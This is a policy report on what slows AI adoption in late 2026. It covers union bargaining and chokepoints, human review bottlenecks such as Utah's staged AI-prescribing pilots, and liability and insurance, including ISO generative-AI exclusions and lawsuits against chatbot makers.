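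Since 1960, shipping companies have compensated members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) for work lost to containers by paying $1 for each ton of containerised cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack. Later contracts added two more charges of the same size. The money supplements dockers' wages and helps to pay for their healthcare. Because the charges depend on the amount of cargo, they bring in money even if a terminal needs fewer workers. But inflation has cut the value of the original $1 charge by about 90% since 1960.

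### Film studios and car plants

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, partly over AI. The writers won rules that stop studios from treating AI as a writer or using AI drafts to reduce a writer's pay and credit. The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them.

The unions renewed these contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers' agreement runs until 1 May 2030, and their union said it built on the gains of 2023 "in the face of industry contraction" (WGA, 2026). The actors' agreement adds protections against synthetic performers (characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor), according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that actors in television animation approved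 four-year contracts in October.

Studios had asked the writers for a five-year contract instead of the usual three, according to Screen Daily. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, agreed to a fourth year only after the employers made it worthwhile, as the union explains in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The extra year protects both sides from a strike, but it also fixes the rules on AI until 2030 while the technology keeps changing. If a new kind of AI production that the contracts do not cover appears in 2028, the unions will have less leverage to respond.

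Only about 19% of eligible actors voted, and 4,738 writers did, down from about 9,000 in 2023. More than 90% of voters approved each deal, so the low turnout may only mean that members were content, but it does not suggest that they were eager for another strike.

Actors' right to control digital copies of themselves may outlast the contract's other protections, because an actor who never works again still owns a face and voice that a studio may want. Limits on synthetic performers depend more on studios still needing the union's members. A studio that could make popular films without actors would lose little in a strike, and a new company that had never signed the contract would not be bound by it.

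Car workers face a similar problem when their employer has factories elsewhere. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea warned that no humanoid robot would enter its members' plants without the union's agreement. Hyundai had announced that the robots would start work in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the union does not represent the workers. Even if the union keeps robots out of its members' plants for years, those plants may lose production to one that has them.

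### American unions divided over AI

About one in ten US employees belongs to a union, and those unions disagree about AI. Mills Rodrigo describes the split in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). Construction unions have gained the most from the AI boom. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, while spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. A Northern Virginia branch of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of apprentices to build data centres.

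Construction unions have campaigned against moratoria on data centres in the states and in Congress. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and signed a labour agreement for a large data-centre site in Michigan in April. Their members build the data centres before the automation that those centres make possible, and their work may end once construction is finished.

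The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers in AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said in the summer that the union did not support a national moratorium on data centres, although she had appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to impose one. The office workers' union opposes building data centres. Its president, Tyler Turner, argued in September that unions should unite against them because of the technology they make possible.

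Each of these positions makes sense for the members concerned, but together they prevent unions from using their strongest collective means of resisting AI. Electricians and carpenters could delay a data centre by refusing to build it, while office workers can only ask them to refuse. National union leaders have been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose a data centre in their area. Opponents have instead organised locally and at the ballot box. Many union members also have savings in the stock market, which AI companies have pushed up, so a sharp slowdown in AI could cost them money.

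### Whether labour is strongest before automation

Workers seem to have the most power before machines can do their jobs and the least afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes capable AI agents as "effectively turning capital into labor". An employer facing a strike could then buy more computing power instead of negotiating. On this view, workers should bargain now, while their refusal is still expensive for employers, as the West Coast dockers did in 1960 before containers were widely used.

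The docks also show that workers' power need not fall steadily as jobs disappear. When the labour needed per ship fell from 11,088 hours to 850, each hour that dockers withheld held up about 13 times as much cargo. As long as a machine cannot do the last part of the work, each remaining worker can stop more output than before. Their power collapses only when the employer can automate that part too or find someone else to do it. Telephone strikers likewise lost much of their leverage once calls went through without them.

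A dispute at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in November 2026 shows how much cargo a small group of workers can still threaten to disrupt. About 250 security guards check identification at the terminal gates and patrol the docks. They make up 2% of the ILWU's workforce there, but they work at six terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026). The cargo that autumn included equipment for AI data centres, according to *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (MarineLink, 2026).

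The guards' power came mostly from other workers. Thousands of dockers, clerks and foremen were expected to refuse to cross their picket lines, which would have stopped the cranes and trucks. Levinson describes how a few hundred clerks at the same ports had disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day in this way in 2012. If the terminals needed only the guards, employers could try to replace them with cameras and automatic gates. When a group's power to disrupt depends on solidarity, automation weakens it by removing the colleagues who would join the strike.

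The guards did not have to strike. Reuters' *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (2026) reported an agreement on 21 November, subject to a members' vote. Before the deal, employers had offered to raise average full-time pay from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. For 250 guards, the raise would total about $7 million a year, a small price for keeping the terminals open. An employer can give a few well-placed workers a raise and keep automating everyone else's jobs. Workers at chokepoints therefore slow AI adoption only if they ask for limits on it, and not just for better pay.

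People who think fast automation provokes resistance reply that displaced workers keep their votes. The Swing rioters of 1830, by contrast, had to hope that frightened property owners would vote for change. American dockers already benefit from politicians who want their support.

Votes are slower than strikes, though, and harder to direct at a single issue, because an election decides hundreds of questions at once while a dockers' strike concerns their own terminals. Displaced workers also tend to lose the union that helped them to organise. Weinberg observes that recent American strikes over automation were too far apart to grow into one movement, and that gradual job losses may never bring enough people together at the same time. Fast losses could, especially if many trades lost work at once. Resistance may also depend on whether people can find other jobs, since evidence from the Swing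 riots tentatively suggests that machines provoked less rioting where labourers had alternatives. With US unemployment at 4%, most displaced Americans can still look for work elsewhere.

The two sides are describing different brakes, one being workers' bargaining power and the other their political resistance, and automation can weaken the first while strengthening the second. If workers lose bargaining power before they gain political influence, employers can automate quickly in the meantime. As of late 2026, this looks most likely in office work, where few people belong to unions and a company can often install an AI system without rebuilding anything. Dockers, electricians and others who do physical work have more time.

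### What to measure

The share of output that passes through chokepoints, where one group of workers could stop it by walking out, is a much better guide to whether workers can still slow automation than the number of union members or strikes. For a port, this is the share of cargo that would stop moving, and for an insurer it might be the share of claims that nobody could pay. Anyone measuring it should make two estimates, one assuming that colleagues respect the picket line and one assuming that they don't. For the Los Angeles guards, the first was more than half of the cargo and the second was probably much lower.

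The time an employer needs to replace strikers matters as much. It should include the time to buy, install and test a machine. A firm that has never used AI for a task may need months, while one that already runs an AI system alongside its staff could give the system the rest of their work within days. Pilot schemes can therefore weaken a union long before they lead to any layoffs. A replacement time shorter than strikers can stay out is a useful warning sign.

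For contracts, the test is instead what each term would still do if the jobs were gone. A rule requiring one operator per crane, like the one in the East Coast dock agreement, protects workers only until the contract expires. A payment on each ton of cargo can continue for decades, provided that it rises with prices and the contract specifies who receives it once the original workers have left. The main West Coast dock agreement expires in 2028, and the East Coast dock, writers' and actors' agreements expire in 2030. Unions will then have to renew their protections with whatever bargaining power they still have after AI adoption.

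## Tasks that still wait for a person

Workers can slow AI adoption even when they are not on strike. An insurer's software may assess a claim in seconds, but if an employee has to check every decision, the speed of those checks can limit how fast the insurer processes claims.

### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose each insurance claim takes ten hours of work, including two hours of checking by a person. Even if software did the other eight hours' work instantly, the claim would still take two hours, so the process could become at most five times faster. Software that did the eight hours' work 100 times faster would make the whole process 4.8 times faster. To exceed the fivefold limit, the insurer would have to shorten the check. Cutting it to 12 minutes, or 2% of the original ten hours, would raise the limit to fiftyfold.

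Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If human work takes up a share h of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/h.

The arithmetic also shows why the pressure to automate falls on whatever work people still do, as Genewein and colleagues expect. Halving the time the check takes would have saved the insurer one hour in ten before automation, but would halve the total time afterwards.

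When software takes over part of an office's work, the gain in output can depend on whether staff can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose ten employees process claims at full capacity, and two of them do all the checking. If software takes over the work of the other eight, the office can process five times as many claims, provided those eight can learn to check them. Otherwise the two checkers will get through the same number as before, and output won't rise.

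### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to national output. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy of many tasks in which output is limited by the scarcest ones, which they call weak links. In their model, output is

Y = A (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0,

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and A is the general level of technology. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the others. Because ρ is negative, a large amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

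The model also predicts how income divides between the owners of machines and workers. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers, then

machines' share of income / workers' share = (β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ.

Automating more tasks raises the first term. Building more machines lowers the second, because machine-made things become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them. In one scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Workers still end up with about two-thirds of national income, even though their share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

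The same effect occurs within a single process. If handling a claim costs $100, including $20 for checking, and software cuts the other $80 to $1, checking makes up 95% of the new cost even though it still costs $20.

How long this lasts depends on whether some tasks always remain. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the model to the production of ideas and fits it to American data. In its preliminary, speculative simulation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

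Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that, despite weak links, automating most tasks could raise output a great deal, even if the growth rate later returned to normal. If people still had to do 10% of tasks and every worker moved into them, they could do ten times as much of each, so output could rise at least tenfold.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the world economy, arranges tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. More computing power lets AI do harder tasks. "Digital workers" can then join people on the automated tasks, while the rest still need people. By default, displaced workers switch to the remaining tasks without difficulty. Users can instead choose a setting in which workers never switch, which makes the bottlenecks at those tasks as severe as possible. Real workers would fall somewhere between these two settings.

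GATE leaves out rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In the model, people do only the tasks that AI cannot yet do. GATE's forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how long people will keep jobs that the law reserves for them.

### Why a person is still there

| Reason for the human step | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A musician transcribes a recording that AI gets wrong | Better AI |
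| Physical presence | A nurse takes a blood sample | Better robots, and enough of them |
| Legal signature | A physician signs a prescription | A change to the rule, or a waiver |
| Trust | An operator rides in an elevator that passengers could run | A good safety record and time to get used to it |
| Responsibility | An engineer answers for the design of a bridge | A rule that makes someone else answerable |

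Where machines lack the skill for a task, better AI removes the bottleneck directly, but physical work may take longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which machines take over mental tasks after about 11.5 years and physical ones after about 92. The order is more believable than the dates, which assume that computing power grows by only 22% a year. At that rate, the 80-year gap implies that physical tasks need about ten million times as much computing power as mental ones. If computing power grew fourfold a year, roughly the rate at which Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown, the gap would shrink to about 12 years.

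Better AI does not remove the requirement for a person's signature, although it makes that requirement harder to defend. Some laws require a human decision-maker however good the software is. Distrust can also last for decades after a machine can do the job, as it did with automatic elevators.

A task often waits for a person for several reasons at once. A physician who writes a prescription applies medical skill, provides the signature that the pharmacy needs and can be held responsible if the drug does harm. AI might match the skill next year while the signature and a responsible person are still required. Prescribing would then take as long as before, but it would protect patients less if the physician signed whatever the software suggested.

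### Two bottlenecks that gave way

Mathematicians used to rely on referees to check a new proof line by line. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step. The computer could check it quickly, but the team needed years to rewrite it and finished in 2014.

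AI now does that translation. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language whose software accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. They also list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Referees no longer have to look for gaps in such a proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people choose which matrix to invert.

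Programming offers a similar case. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ported Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer, who would have had to check nearly 49,000 lines a day to read all of it in that time. A port is unusually easy to test because programmers can run the old and new versions and compare the results.

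In both cases a machine could test whether the work was right, and no law required a person to do it. Many other tasks have no such test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

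Firms may also drop a human check before they have a substitute. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, warns that companies that cut staff because AI output looks good can lose the people who are able to find its faults. He cites a 2025 trial by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% is out of date. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to measure performance before removing a check.

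### Utah loosens a human step in stages

Utah has a legal way to remove a signature requirement gradually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field also agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments for $4.99 a month. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

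According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the human check loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews every prescription afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The change at the 100th patient ends the wait, because patients can then collect their medicine before a physician has looked at the case. Physicians still review every prescription, so they save no time until the change at the 500th patient, after which most prescriptions go out without a physician seeing them.

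The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and is not a state endorsement. Utah has relaxed the signature requirement, but the contract forbids Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the software's output causes.

An earlier Utah pilot, with the start-up Doctronic, covers renewals of drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging Utah to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that physicians were still approving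 every renewal and that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before that changed. The board's role is advisory, so it could not withhold permission.

The consumer group Public Citizen also objected. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that renewing a prescription is more than paperwork, because someone may have to notice an overdue blood test, a new side effect or a clash with another drug. If so, waiving the legal requirement for a signature doesn't remove the need for skill.

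### What evidence should permit each stage

A count of patients is weak evidence by itself. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free prescriptions. For a skin cream, 500 may be enough, because most mistakes will be mild and patients can stop using it. Heart drugs would require many more.

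Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure. Doctronic reports that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). At that rate, 500 cases would produce about five disagreements. Four might concern the strength of a cream and the fifth an overlooked pregnancy. Utah's approach to Doctronic is sensible because reviewers examine each disagreement and score its risk. They should also look for cases where the software and the physician made the same mistake.

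Before the state lets prescriptions go out unreviewed, it should make sure the reviewers are paying attention, because a high rate of agreement with the software might only show that busy physicians click "approve". It could add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and count how many the physicians catch. It could also have some physicians decide on a treatment before they see the software's choice.

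Physicians should move from reviewing everything to checking a sample only after enough time has passed and enough patients have been treated. A popular service could reach its 500th patient before the first few have used their cream long enough to report side effects. The state could require a minimum follow-up period, however quickly patients sign up.

The size of the weekly sample then determines how long a new fault stays hidden. Suppose the software issues 2,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a fault makes 1% of all prescriptions harmful. The physician would take about five weeks, on average, to find a harmful one, and by then about 100 patients would have received one. A larger sample would shorten the delay, as would an easy way for patients and pharmacists to report problems. The state should also restore full review after a serious error or a major change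 to the software, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and changing how organisations work more widely. Narayanan has drawn a comparison with electricity, which factories had to reorganise to use well.

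Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that the pace of adoption will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask how to make trials quicker, instead of treating them as irrelevant or as a permanent limit.

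Surveys from 2026 mostly fit this view. The software company ServiceNow found that 59% of organisations used AI agents, but only 9% had made meaningful progress on processes in which AI carries out many steps by itself. Bain's *AI-Focused Organizational Changes Underperform Other Reorganizations* (2026) reports that companies find it harder to reorganise around AI than to make other kinds of change. Both companies sell help with such problems, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulty. The surveys also cover existing organisations, which, unlike new ones, have old habits to change.

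A firm that starts out automated has no such habits. In another article, Bain argues that most delay inside companies comes from meetings, reviews and handovers that exist only because people needed to coordinate. On that view, a new company could skip them, and an established rival might lose its customers before it finished reorganising. Hofmann, writing for the consultancy Insigniam, says that firms built around AI have grown faster than any earlier group of technology companies, while most corporate AI trials brought no measurable return. This evidence is weak, because fast-growing start-ups attract more attention than failed ones. But it points to a gap in the argument that organisations set the pace of AI adoption, because an economy can change by replacing slow firms as well as by reforming them.

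New firms still face the other bottlenecks. Doctronic had no old way of renewing prescriptions to unlearn, but it could not operate without a waiver from Utah. A start-up also has to win customers' trust, and a robotaxi company has to buy cars. Where customers can switch online and firms need no licence, as in much software and office work, organisational habits are likely to hold AI back for years at most. In medicine and other licensed trades, a delay of decades is more plausible.

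### Delay without direction

Most bottlenecks are a constant friction that delays good and bad systems alike. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but somebody has to use it to study the effects of the change or prepare for them.

A human step becomes a responsive brake when the person can recognise harm and refuse. The physicians in Utah's first stage can do both. If a company gave each of them ten times as many cases, they might still sign every one with little chance of spotting a mistake, and the step would still cause delay but would have lost most of its protective effect.

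Bottlenecks also do little to stop people who want to cause damage. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can disable a whole system. For example, a criminal can use AI to attack a bank's computers without waiting for the bank to reorganise.

### What to measure

A good measure of how much of a firm's work still waits for people is the share of each case's time, from start to finish, spent waiting for a person. Surveys that ask whether the firm uses AI reveal little about this. The measure should include time in a queue, because a claim can wait three days for a ten-minute check. Recording the reason for each wait would show which waits the next AI model could remove and which could be removed only by a new law.

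When human review is meant to protect people, the useful figures are how many cases each reviewer handles per hour and how often reviewers reject or change the result. A falling rejection rate could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking. Planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch would distinguish the two.

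## Liability and insurance

In Utah, Nolla remains liable for its software's prescriptions even after physicians stop approving them in advance. A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to make its system safer or withhold it.

### How the prospect of damages slows a deployment

A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system weighs the gain it expects against the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a hospital group would gain $500,000 a year from software that reads scans, with a 2% yearly chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit. Expected damages are $200,000 a year, so the group goes ahead. If the chance were 6%, expected damages would be $600,000, and the group would wait, add safeguards or use the software only for simple cases. Liability is therefore a brake that responds to the level of risk, and it can work before anyone gets hurt if the company foresees that risk.

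Insurance replaces uncertain damages with a fixed premium. An insurer might charge the group $250,000 a year to cover the 2% risk. If an insurer cannot estimate the risk, it may refuse to cover it, leaving the group to pay for any loss itself.

What a company expects to pay also depends on the legal rule:

- Negligence makes a person or company pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.
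- Strict liability makes them pay for harm they cause, however careful they were.
- Product liability makes manufacturers and some sellers pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

Damages for one injury rarely stop a rich company. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in 2023, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits did far more to stop Cruise. Punitive damages, which courts add as punishment, can make an award much larger. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive.

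### When a company cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this affects safety.

Suppose a company has $10 million and plans a deployment with a 1% chance of causing $200 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its expected payment is $100,000. It will go ahead if it expects to gain $150,000 from the deployment. It will also spend too little on safety, because halving the risk would prevent $1 million of expected harm but save the company only $50,000.

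Such a company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost $2 million at a fair price, and 95% of that would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave its victims to bear.

Compulsory insurance makes the company face the full $2 million and gives victims someone who can pay. Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the insurance's effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is.

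| | No insurance | Full cover, premium follows the risk | Full cover, same premium for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the company | $100,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| What it saves by halving the risk | $50,000 | $1 million | Nothing |

If the premium rises and falls with the risk, the company will buy any safeguard that halves the risk for less than $1 million. If the premium is fixed, fewer companies will deploy, but those that do will have less reason to be careful than if they were uninsured. Shavell finds that requiring companies to hold minimum assets may work better in that case. Requiring insurance or minimum assets can also shut out useful firms. A start-up with $1 million cannot pay a $2 million premium, even if its product would bring benefits worth $5 million.

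Negligence is less vulnerable to this problem than strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the safeguard costs $80,000 and courts would accept it as proper care. Under strict liability, the uninsured company would skip it to save a net $30,000. Under negligence, it would buy the safeguard because that removes the whole $100,000 of expected payments. This works only if courts know what proper care is, which is difficult with a new technology.

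The biggest technology companies can pay for most accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each cover a loss of that size. He thought such a loss would probably bankrupt smaller developers and might force Anthropic and OpenAI to raise new money. Those two have grown a great deal since, so the problem is now mainly with smaller companies, including the many that build products on other firms' models. Ordinary policies offer little help to anyone in a catastrophe, because they exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

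### The insurance market in 2026

Ordinary business policies used to cover many losses involving AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" cover with the cover that insurers unintentionally provided for hacking losses 20 years ago. Insurers responded to the hacking losses by excluding them and selling separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording for much of the US market. It has published optional exclusions for generative AI, which it defines as a trained system able to create content such as text, images or code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

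- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a policy's section on products and completed work.

Insurers quickly sought permission to use the forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. It covers every state except Minnesota, although *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that insurers have won approval in all 50.

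The number of filings does not show how many customers have lost cover. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that an insurer can file a form and keep it in reserve, or apply it only to risky customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Insurers have good reason to worry about AI because one faulty model can make the same mistake for every customer who uses it. They can cover fires, by contrast, because most buildings do not burn down in the same week. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection camera that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse these customers altogether.

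Specialist insurers are selling some of the missing cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists policies from Munich Re and several start-ups, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Armilla AI, one of the start-ups, includes an independent assessment of the customer's system with each policy. Testudo, another start-up, can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's model provider, application and business, according to S&P Global. Armilla's method is slower and more expensive, but it should improve safety more, because an insurer can't find out in an hour how carefully a customer checks its AI's work.

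### Whether an exclusion slows adoption

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy slows adoption only if the customer knows about it. Lucas (2026) tells insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most of their clients have not checked their cover. Rosanes (2026) writes in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that brokers may not have noticed the gaps either.

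Suppose a building contractor has $200,000 in assets and believes it has $1 million in insurance cover. It uses AI to help with one drawing, the drawing contains a mistake, and someone suffers a $1 million injury. The broadest ISO form excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, so the insurer may refuse to pay even though people did the rest of the job. The broker Gallagher warns, in an example reported in MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*, that an employee's approval of the drawing may not help. If the insurer refuses, the victim can collect at most $200,000. The exclusion also didn't lead the contractor to use less AI, because the contractor believed it was covered.

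A company that knows about the exclusion and has enough assets to lose may use AI more carefully, avoid it for risky work or buy specialist cover. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone replacement among the policies that state regulators approve for contractors. A small contractor may therefore keep using AI and risk bankruptcy, or hide its use from the insurer.

Even a well-known exclusion is mostly a constant friction, because careful and careless users lose the same cover. Speakers at the webinar that Big “I” summarises expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. That would give customers a reason to keep records and improve their safeguards. In the meantime, regulators could require insurers to tell customers plainly at renewal which uses of AI are no longer covered. Some customers would then adopt AI more slowly,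 and others would at least know to look for replacement cover.

### What automation does to liability

A liability claim requires a victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay, none of which requires a workforce. Courts can order a company with no employees to pay damages, and the company cannot replace the person suing it with a machine. By the four questions, liability has low human dependence, so automation should weaken it much less than it weakens strikes.

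Automation can still make a case harder to prove. Employees often supply the evidence of what a company knew, through emails, testimony or leaks. An automated company may have detailed logs instead, but a victim can use them only if the company has to keep them and hand them over.

Automation may also leave courts with fewer human decisions to examine in negligence cases. When a person uses a simple AI tool, a court can ask whether the user was careless or whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that both grounds for liability are weaker when a system is more autonomous, because the user did not control what it did and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

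When many agents contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to trace it to any particular person's decision, according to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, if one company's purchasing agent misreads another company's price list, a third company's agent approves the order, and a factory receives the wrong chemical, each company can blame the other two.

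*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that negligence and product liability already give courts the tools they need. It concedes that cause can be hard to establish, as it was when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators examined the safety driver's inattention, the car's software and Uber's safety practices, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with the pedestrian's relatives within two weeks even though the cause was unclear, but the death was widely reported and the company was rich.

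Jurors complicate liability further because many blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents among a victim, a user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

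Three participants first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%. Where compensation falls with a victim's share of fault, the third participant's change would reduce the payment for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000. In states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the victim would receive nothing under all three divisions.

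In 73% of cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% if spreading that share proportionally does not count. Participants read short descriptions online without deliberating, so juries may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests a company could gain by describing its system as autonomous.

Courts could prevent this by treating an AI agent as they treat an employee. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if its managers were not careless. If replacing a clerk with an agent removed that responsibility, the law would in effect subsidise automation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another remedy, joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full damages from any one of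 them, and the defendants would settle their shares among themselves. In the chemical example, the factory could recover its whole loss from one company instead of suing three for a third each.

AI might also strengthen liability by making it cheaper to sue. Few lawyers will take a $3,000 claim, but software could help thousands of people file one each. Something similar happened to the delivery company DoorDash, whose contracts required couriers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. In 2019 about 6,000 of them filed claims at the same time, and DoorDash faced nearly $12 million in filing fees. Cheaper filing would also bring more weak claims, and defendants would use AI too, so courts might become slower unless they automated some of their own work.

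### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

The best-known US case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for product liability, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

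Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son's death. Regulators and politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. OpenAI acted faster, introducing parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it. In court, it denied causing the death and tried to shift fault to the boy by arguing that he had misused ChatGPT.

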